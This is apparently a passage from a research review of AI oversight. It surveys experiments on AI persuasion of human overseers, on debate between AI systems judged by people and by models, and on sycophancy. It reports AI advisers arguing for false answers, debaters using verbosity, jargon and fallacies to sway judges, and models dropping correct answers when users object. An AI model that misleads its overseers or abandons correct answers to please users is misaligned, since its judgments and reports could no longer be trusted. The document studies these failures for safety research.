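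An overseer who doesn't argue back may lose useful evidence. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisers abandoned the answer they had been told to defend in 8% of the conversations in which it was false, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. A concession was a very good sign that the answer was wrong, and advisers conceded false answers more often when the participant had disagreed from the start. But almost all of these concessions came from the older GPT-4.5. GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations, so overseers may not be able to rely on this sign with newer models.

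**Expertise.** Knowledge seems to help, but only modestly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much knowledge protects someone from the AI alone.

Studies that look at this more directly have conflicting results. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment in which an AI recommended stocks, people who rated their own expertise lower moved further towards its recommendation. Jones and colleagues found that self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability predicted more accurate first answers but no greater resistance to the AI. "Need for cognition", a liking for effortful thinking, did predict resistance. Neither study is a good test of expert oversight. The stock result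 was exploratory, and only 3% of the self-ratings in Jones and colleagues' experiments were "advanced". None of these experiments had specialists judge an argument in their own field.

Familiarity with AI raises a problem similar to the one with warnings. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, but this result combines arguments for conspiracy theories with arguments against them, so it doesn't show that these users were better at telling the two apart.

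**Incentives.** The quiz takers were paid for correct answers, but Claude's false arguments still lowered their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Payment may have helped them tell good arguments from bad, since their truth advantage was much larger than that of Jones and colleagues' participants, who earned nothing extra for right answers. However, the studies used different questions and different models, so payment may not be the reason.

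Responsibility for a decision might have a similar effect. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory greatly reduced people's willingness to share posts supporting it, while arguments for it had little effect on sharing, even when they changed what people believed. Costello and colleagues suggest people are more careful about what they say in public. An overseer who has to defend a verdict under their own name might be more careful too, but nobody in these studies had to do that.

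**Feedback.** People can learn to distrust an unreliable AI if someone tells them when it is wrong. In the last conversation of one experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI argued against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. The table shows the share of participants it persuaded, by its record in the previous four conversations.

| AI's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the right answer each time | Participants received no feedback |
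|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right. In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, quiz takers' compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question, and more sharply after they had confidently rejected one of its arguments.

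Feedback is hardest to get where oversight is most difficult, because nobody has the correct answers to check against. Even with feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants could not tell why the AI had been wrong. They thought it about as likely that the AI had made honest mistakes as that someone had told it to mislead them. An overseer who made the same error might treat a deceptive system as merely unreliable.

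Overseers can look things up, while both Liu and colleagues and Jones and colleagues told their participants not to. The ability to check claims is probably the overseer's greatest advantage, but checking takes time. An uncapped AI made about 37 factual claims in a 14-minute conversation, and checking them all at five minutes each would take about three hours.

Checking each claim also misses arguments that mislead with true statements. In Costello and colleagues' first three experiments, most of what the AI said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate. In the first two, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate. An overseer who checked those claims one by one would have found little wrong. The AI misled people by leaving out information, which an opposing AI would have a reason to point out.

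## Whether people judge better after hearing two AI systems argue

An opponent's objection helps only if the judge understands it and weighs it correctly. Since 2022, several research groups have tested whether people do this, using questions with known answers so they could count how often the judge chose the correct one.

### Stories the judge could not read

The early experiments used reading comprehension. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for competing answers to hard questions about a long story, which the judges also had a short time to skim. The debates lasted one or two turns and didn't make the judges more accurate.

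Julian Michael and colleagues widened the gap between debaters and judges in 2023. According to Michael's 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they hired about half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the verified quotations they chose to show. Judges were right significantly more often after a debate than after a consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Akbir Khan and colleagues made the same comparison in 2024 with AI debaters. Judges were again more accurate after a debate, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

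These gains are hard to interpret because the judges lacked information, not ability. Most of them could presumably have answered the questions by reading the story, and the debaters gave them relevant passages that were guaranteed to be real. Someone overseeing a more capable AI often lacks the ability instead. They may have all the code or the whole proof and still be unable to tell whether it is right, and nobody can certify the difficult steps for them.

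Hiding the text also favours debate in the comparison with consultancy. A consultant defending the wrong answer may never show the judge the passage that supports the right one, whereas in a debate one side always has a reason to quote it. Debate may therefore have won because it gave judges fuller evidence, which is useful but is not the same as helping them follow an argument beyond their own ability.

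### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose topics on which people already had opinions and did not use hidden text. Judges with either mainstream or sceptical views assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Each judge talked either with two AI advisers on opposite sides or with a single adviser. GPT-4o played all the advisers.

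Judges' accuracy was 4 to 10% higher after debate than after consultancy across the two subjects. On COVID-19, debate's advantage was 15.2% among judges with mainstream views and 4.7% among sceptics. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak (p = 0.13), so these figures give little support to the idea that debate mostly helps people who already hold sound beliefs. Mainstream judges also tended to do worse than sceptics after consultancy, which left them more room to improve, and the two groups were about equally accurate after debate.

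The debaters argued mainly by citing conflicting evidence, which they did on about two thirds of the claims. They rarely told stories or tried to build rapport. An ordinary model told to argue a side behaved this way, but a model rewarded for winning might not.

### Claims about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten subjects that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements for each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. The 507 people in their analysis were non-experts recruited online who had been told not to look anything up. Each person took part in one debate or one consultancy, in which Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

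One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights and so constrained an existing market, while the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. The debaters also had to stay consistent with a broader position, here on whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. One debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

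| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Moved from wrong to right | Moved from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people | 57 to 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people | 58 to 68 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate.

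The headline gain of 16 points comes from only 92 people, who happened to start below chance and so had plenty of room to improve. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before a group discussion, so their answers provide a check. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither change was significant on its own. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people moving from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. The true gain is therefore probably closer to 10 points than to 16, but with this many people it is unlikely to be due to chance.

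In terms of the conversion rates from the first section, debate corrected about 35% of the people who started out wrong and misled about 16% of those who started out right, which is a truth advantage. At those rates, debate makes judges more accurate if they start below about 69% accuracy and less accurate if they start above it. This threshold is only a rough guide, since people who know more would presumably be harder to mislead.

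Among the 92 people, most of those who began with the wrong broad belief (for example, that supersonic aircraft had never worked) still chose the false statement after the debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, and the accuracy of those who began with the correct broad belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, though both increases could be due to chance.

Judges' confidence was somewhat informative about whether they were right. After a debate, they were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. An overseer who acted only on judgments that confident would leave nearly three quarters of cases undecided and would still be wrong in a quarter of the rest.

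### Does the correction carry over?

Debate would help an overseer more if correcting one mistake also corrected related ones. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the supersonic ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

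These people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, mainly because 58.4% is almost the same as the accuracy in the ordinary debate condition. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show that they are equal. The 58.4% is also not significantly better than guessing.

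The test was also fairly easy. Both questions depended on the same broad fact, and the debaters had to argue about that fact for either question. Anyone convinced by the first debate that Concorde existed had most of what they needed to answer the second question.

### What made these questions judgeable

These debates involved no story hidden from the judges, but a fact such as Concorde's first commercial flight informs a judge in much the same way as a quotation from a story. The judges lacked knowledge, and none of the questions needed a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

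The rule about broad positions may also have made lying harder than usual. Without it, a debater could have conceded that Concorde flew and disputed only the American ban, which is a much easier falsehood to defend. Carro and colleagues introduced the rule because they worried that the debaters, whose training had made them truthful, would otherwise start agreeing with each other. No specialists checked the statements.

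### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several people judge a debate better than one. Afterwards, they put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 groups in all, and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant.

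Most of that improvement came from the debate, since individual judges improved too. Voting added a few points, about what one would expect from cancelling out random errors. If three independent judges are each right 59% of the time, their majority vote will be right about 63% of the time, which is close to what the groups achieved.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one condition, small groups discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed it with two AI models, one defending each statement, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Average confidence rose by about 5 points in both conditions, so people became more certain without clearly becoming more accurate, much as they did after consultancy.

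### AI judges on the same debates

The AI judges in this experiment started from a very different position, because most of them already knew the answers.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

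Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies, after which its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but not, in most cases, weaker AI models. Some of that contrast comes from the judges' different starting accuracies. A judge that began at 85% accuracy and changed its mind at the same rates as the human judges would end at about 77%, slightly below where Claude Sonnet 4 finished. But GPT-5.2 started equally high and improved, so a high starting point doesn't rule out a gain.

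Carro and colleagues created AI judges with mistaken beliefs by instructing the models to hold them. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when it started with a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% when it started with a true one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% with a false belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% with a true one, as if the judge were deferring to whoever was speaking. Some models responded better, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief.

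These results are hard to compare with the human ones, because telling a model to hold a belief may not make it believe anything. Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view and also to change its mind if it heard strong reasons. A judge that stuck to a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

Panels of AI judges did little better. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8% accuracy by majority vote, which could be chance, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8% of the time) than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). Panels of mixed models showed the reverse pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy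 of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in mixed panels also had personas that differed in traits such as religion and political affiliation, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models.

### Debate compared with taking the AI's word

Most of these experiments compare debate with a consultant who is wrong half the time, so deferring to the consultant is no better than tossing a coin. In ordinary use, an AI system is usually right, and an overseer who accepts its answers may do quite well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that oversight methods should have to do better than this kind of deference. They knew of no published test in which a method had done so with human judges and a frontier model.

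Their main experiment shows how difficult that can be. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, over several weeks, on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, the participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants were right on 74%. A second group, who also received a list of research suggestions from GPT-4, were right on 73%.

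Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant concluded that the AI's answer must be correct after finding nothing that "specifically disputed" it. GPT-4's suggestions were part of the problem. When GPT-4 was wrong, specialists judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

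This evidence is about checking an AI's answer rather than about debate, but it weakens the hope from the previous section that being able to look things up would protect an overseer. It also suggests that judges who know which answer the AI favours may enter a debate already leaning towards it. An opposing AI could help by pointing out the contradiction that people failed to find for themselves.

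Recchia and colleagues had tried something similar in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it before answering were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The paired arguments may have reduced the loss of accuracy, but they did not make people more accurate than the model. Neither argument was written in reply to the other, so the experiment was a weak test of debate.

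Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, longer conversations with the model were associated with less accurate answers, and people did best when they did not talk to it at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If someone knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the others, deferring in this way gives 85% accuracy without the person evaluating any arguments. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

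Debate looks weaker when compared with asking an AI model directly. The people who read debates in the experiment by Carro and colleagues ended with about 59% accuracy, while AI judges given the same questions with no debate and no assigned beliefs averaged about 80%. Someone who wanted the right answer would have done better to ask one of those models and believe it, but that works only if the model is honest. Comparing debate with a consultant who is wrong half the time is a better test of whether debate protects a judge from an adviser they can't trust, and debate does seem to help in that comparison.

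### Rhetorical tricks in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used debates about detective stories to test how far a debater's way of arguing can move a judge. This was a different team from the one that ran the quiz experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story, which the judge had not read. They took turns describing the scene, making their case and rebutting the other side.

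The experimenters then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment and left the other side's words unchanged. In some debates they rewrote the side accusing the culprit, and in others the side accusing the innocent suspect, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people saw one debate and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit.

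| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Wrote at greater length and added another supporting reason | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | Rearranged the case so that an early piece of information dominated | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language that added no substance | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as straw men and false dilemmas | 7.1 points |
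| All four together | | 8.6 points |

The overall shift was statistically significant (p = 0.002), with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. It means a debater who would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time with one of these techniques, whether or not they were right. No single technique had a significant effect, because relatively few people saw each one. The experiment also couldn't show that any technique worked better than another.

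The way the experimenters selected debates probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. They tried each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if it swayed at least one of them in the intended direction and none in the other. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well jargon usually works, but the procedure reasonably imitates a system that drafts many arguments and submits the most promising, as in the earlier example of a judge who accepts 1% of bad arguments.

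The other feature, that the opponent's words stayed the same, matters more. It meant the opponent could not point out that the other side was padding its case or committing a fallacy, which is the main protection debate is supposed to provide.

Some evidence suggests that such a warning would have helped. About 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used a manipulative style, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants answered the question about style after giving their verdict, and those who had already rejected one side may have been more willing to call it manipulative.

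Judges also did much better when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63% right) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the same side always went first in each, so the gap may have arisen because two of the stories were harder than the other two.

People who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that checklists could direct judges towards this kind of evidence, as reformers have proposed for courtrooms. Their experiment doesn't show that this would work, because the people who focused on physical evidence may have been better judges to begin with.

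### Why debate can help and still reward tricks

The results from Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Carro and colleagues gave both sides the same model and instructions, and counted how often the side defending the truth won. Liu and colleagues gave one side an extra technique and counted how many more verdicts it won. A judge can favour the truth when the debaters are evenly matched and still favour whichever debater is wordier.

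The effect on training depends on how much being right and using rhetoric each improve a debater's chance of winning. In the combined results from Carro and colleagues, the true side won about 59% of the time and the false side 41%, an advantage of about 17 points for being right. In the detective debates, the true side won only about 52% of the time, averaged over the two speaking orders. That advantage was about 4 points, while adding one of the rhetorical techniques raised a debater's chance of winning by nearly 9. A system trained on those verdicts would therefore have gained more from improving its rhetoric than from accusing the right suspect.

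The results probably differ because the questions did. Carro and colleagues' false debaters had to deny facts such as the existence of Concorde, whereas Liu and colleagues chose, as the wrong answer, the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had found most suspicious. When the evidence is nearly balanced, the debater defending the truth has less of an advantage, and presentation can decide who wins. The evidence on hard oversight questions is likely to be nearly balanced too, as it was in the detective stories.

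If both debaters learned the same techniques, the effects might largely cancel out. The true side would then win about as often as before, but the debates would be longer and harder to follow. Accuracy would fall only if the techniques helped the wrong side more. That is plausible, since a debater arguing for the wrong answer has more to gain from distracting the judge. The detective debates didn't test this, because only one side ever used the techniques.

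In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael suggests that judges could refuse to credit a debater who breaks agreed rules of good faith, with the opponent pointing out violations. The detective debates would be a good place to test this, by letting the opponent respond to each manipulated argument.

### Debaters who learn from human verdicts

None of the AI debaters in these studies learned from the people judging them, which is the largest gap in this evidence. Carro et al. and Rahman et al. used existing models and told them which side to argue. Liu et al. told theirs which techniques to use, drawn from published lists of known biases. A debater trained over many rounds against human judges could find weaknesses that aren't on any list, or learn which techniques work on which kinds of people. Its opponent would also be learning, and might get better at exposing those techniques. An experiment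 in which each debate happens once can't show which side would learn faster.

Carro and colleagues also note that their debaters argued for statements chosen in advance. Their results therefore show how judges do on typical claims. But a trained debater would look for the claims that judges get wrong, as in Hilton and Irving's example, in which debaters steer a judge towards unusual questions.

The judges in the recent experiments were members of the public who mostly lacked the relevant knowledge, and none was a specialist with time to check a difficult argument in their own field. Participants in Carro and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' studies each judged only one debate, so they could not learn from their mistakes as a professional overseer might. None of the questions required the kind of long, interlocking argument in which Barnes and Christiano found that even the honest debater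 could not locate the flaw.

Training debaters on human verdicts would be expensive. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people to get 507 usable responses, and a training run needs far more verdicts than that. Michael expects that debate could compete only after receiving the sort of investment that companies already put into RLHF. So far, researchers who train debaters have mostly used AI judges.

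## Whether AI judges resist better than people

An AI judge can give as many verdicts as training requires, and it doesn't tire. Its faults are also much easier to measure than a person's, because experimenters can reset it and show it the same case with one detail changed, whereas a person would remember the first version. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made about five million calls to language models to test four AI judges on nine sets of questions.

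The verdicts can still be wrong. A model trained on human writing and feedback may have picked up human biases, and it may have others that people lack. Every copy of a model has the same faults, which may be why panels of identical judges did little better than a single judge in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

### What moves people and what moves models

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models using online discussions in which the original poster had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. The strongest cues were the same for both. Beyond those, people responded more to new content and assertive language, while models responded more to formatting and to replies that stayed close to the topic. Models also gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, and less to emotional appeals. Resistance to emotional appeals is useful in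 a judge, but a system seeking approval can easily improve its formatting and sound like an expert.

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different political outlooks in 500 invented criminal cases. For most models, adding an emotional statement from the defendant left about 70–80% of verdicts unchanged. For 15 of the 20, the statement made verdicts slightly harsher on average. Wu notes that studies of human jurors have found similar patterns, and that both human jurors and the models were harsher on defendants whose background was unlike their own. However, the models were told to play a particular kind of person, so these biases may come from the role rather than from how the models judge without one.

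### When a critic helps an AI judge

Early results for debate with AI judges were mixed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When consultants could choose which answer to defend, judges were equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

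*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* returned to the harder case, in which nothing is hidden. A model called the proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Neither the proposer nor the critic was assigned a position to defend. The consultancy version had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce the new grid exactly.

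The table shows each pairing's gain in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the proposer solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |
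| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B depended partly on the judge's original prompt, which urged scepticism and led the judge to reject many right answers in consultancy. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, but remained significant.

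Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its rejection rate for right ones. Catching wrong answers is more valuable in training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards it, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Adding a second consultant to match the extra computing that a critic uses did not close the gap on the code tasks.

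Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In 94–99% of cases, the judge reached the same verdict after reading only the solution and the critic's first message as it did after a full debate. The theory of debate relies on many rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, but here a single message was usually enough. Later rounds might matter more on problems that are harder to narrow down, or once debaters have been trained to use them.

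### Claims to verify and testimony to summarise

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes two debates that show why the pairings differed. In the first, the task was to build a tree (a branching network) of n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's code treated a request as impossible only when s was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, found that the code passed, and accepted it. When a critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, the judge derived this limit for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total can't be lower than 5, and rejected the code.

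In the second debate, the code worked for every input except n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, although the code had no such rule. The judge then confidently dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at checking solutions than at producing them, and better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. All five pairings met the first condition, including the two that failed. Those two fell short on the second, since one critic was less than a point better than its judge and the other was slightly worse.

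The other condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims rather than accepting and summarising them. To measure this, the researchers read the judges' written reasoning in cases where the verdict was correct and counted how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Judge | Consultancy | Full debate | Critic's first message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
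| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The two weakest judges did a fair amount of checking on their own. They checked less when a critic was present, as if the critic had done it for them, and people can do this too.

With only five pairings, the explanation is tentative. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell whether either alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test both conditions on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on debate.

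In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so developers could have got about the same accuracy by using the critic's verdicts. Like asking a model for the answer directly, that is safe only if the critic is honest, and no critic in this experiment was trying to mislead. The high rates of checking are encouraging, but they don't show how well the judges would handle a false objection designed to survive a check.

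The method may also be harder to use outside code and puzzles. In pilot debates on mathematics problems, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. A judge could then wrongly reject a right answer because a critic had correctly pointed out a bad step.

### Judges of legal arguments

Many of the questions overseers face have no known correct answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied AI judges on such questions, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides of each case. The experimenters randomly paired arguments by different models and showed them to 20 judge set-ups, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning.

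Since each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, a judge that ignored the arguments would let each one win about half the time. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this may be legitimate, since Suttle and Lillis want a judge to be persuadable as long as the advocates' skill doesn't decide the case. They found some sign that substance mattered. Giving an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case raised its success rate in all eight comparisons, although only one increase was significant on its own. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who rated the arguments put it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so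 their ratings are not a very reliable standard.

The effect of order is harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis reran the cases that paired the strongest advocate with the weakest, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of cases, depending on the judge. Eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured one position, either first or second.

Part of this is ordinary inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time when it read no arguments, so two runs could disagree up to about 15% of the time. That may fully explain why 11% of its verdicts changed when the order was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two runs could disagree about 6% of the time, but reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts. Both models were using the settings with more reasoning. Developers can find unreliable verdicts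 by running each case in both orders, but this doesn't correct them, and Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders made little difference to accuracy.

Suttle and Lillis also show that a judge can look resistant because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the judge least affected by the advocates' skill. But when it heard only an argument against its first verdict, it reversed that verdict about 80% of the time. Two opposing arguments apparently moved it about equally, whatever their quality. It also changed 58% of its verdicts when the order of the arguments changed. Larger models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed their verdicts less than 20% of the time in the one-sided test, which suggests that they had views of their own.

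Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases when it read only the facts and the opposing argument, and in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. People often become more attached to an answer once they have given it, and the GPT models showed a similar tendency, but all four Claude set-ups changed their verdicts more often when they could see their earlier answer.

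### Giving way when a user objects

Abandoning a correct answer because someone disagrees is one of the simplest forms of sycophancy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after a user asked whether they were sure, and average accuracy fell by 17%. Newer models still did this in *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), where they reviewed correct engineering coursework from a student who insisted that it was wrong. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, agreed with the student on 35% of the problems that they could solve themselves. The rate ranged from 20% for MiniMax-M3 to 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

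An AI judge doesn't usually talk to a user, but it may have to answer a consultant that objects to its first opinion. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much the format of an opposing answer matters. They took questions on which two models disagreed and gave one model's answer to the other, either as a user's objection or as one of two answers to compare. The table gives averages for eight models.

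| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compared both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |
| User objected and gave full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| User said only what the answer should be | 76% | 93% |
| Formal request to assess the bare answer | 16% | 32% |

Users were by far the most persuasive when they casually asserted an answer without giving reasons. The same answer, still without reasons, moved the models much less when it was phrased formally, so the models were responding to the way the user spoke.

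Among the formats that included reasons, comparing the answers side by side was best at keeping models from abandoning right answers, but it also made them slower to correct wrong ones. If a model starts out right half the time, comparing raises its accuracy by about 12 points, a reasoned objection by about 11 and a bare assertion by about 9. So when good and bad objections are equally common, the format affects how often a judge changes its mind much more than it affects accuracy. The format affects accuracy more when most of the objections are wrong, as they would be if a system were defending bad work.

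AI judges have an advantage over people because developers can control the format. Developers can start a new session, so that the judge has no earlier answer to defend or abandon, and present the dispute as one between two other parties. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* also found that models were harder to persuade as observers than as the person being addressed.

Good reasoning ability only partly protects models from persuasion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models a wrong answer along with each exercise. When the answer came with a justification that a strong model had produced while making that mistake, average performance fell by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of suggestion. Some of the best reasoners, including DeepSeek V3.2, were among the most vulnerable. Overseers will mostly face this kind of plausible but wrong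 justification from a capable model.

### Where the habit comes from

A common explanation is that models learn to give way because human raters reward agreement. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. When a user doubted a correct answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept it. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model.

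However, human preferences may not be the main cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was strongest after the models had learned to imitate example conversations, and training on preferences then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage of training.

When the user named a different answer, the trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. OLMo 2 switched even on the answers it had held most firmly. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because someone weighing evidence would be less likely to give up a firm answer than a doubtful one.

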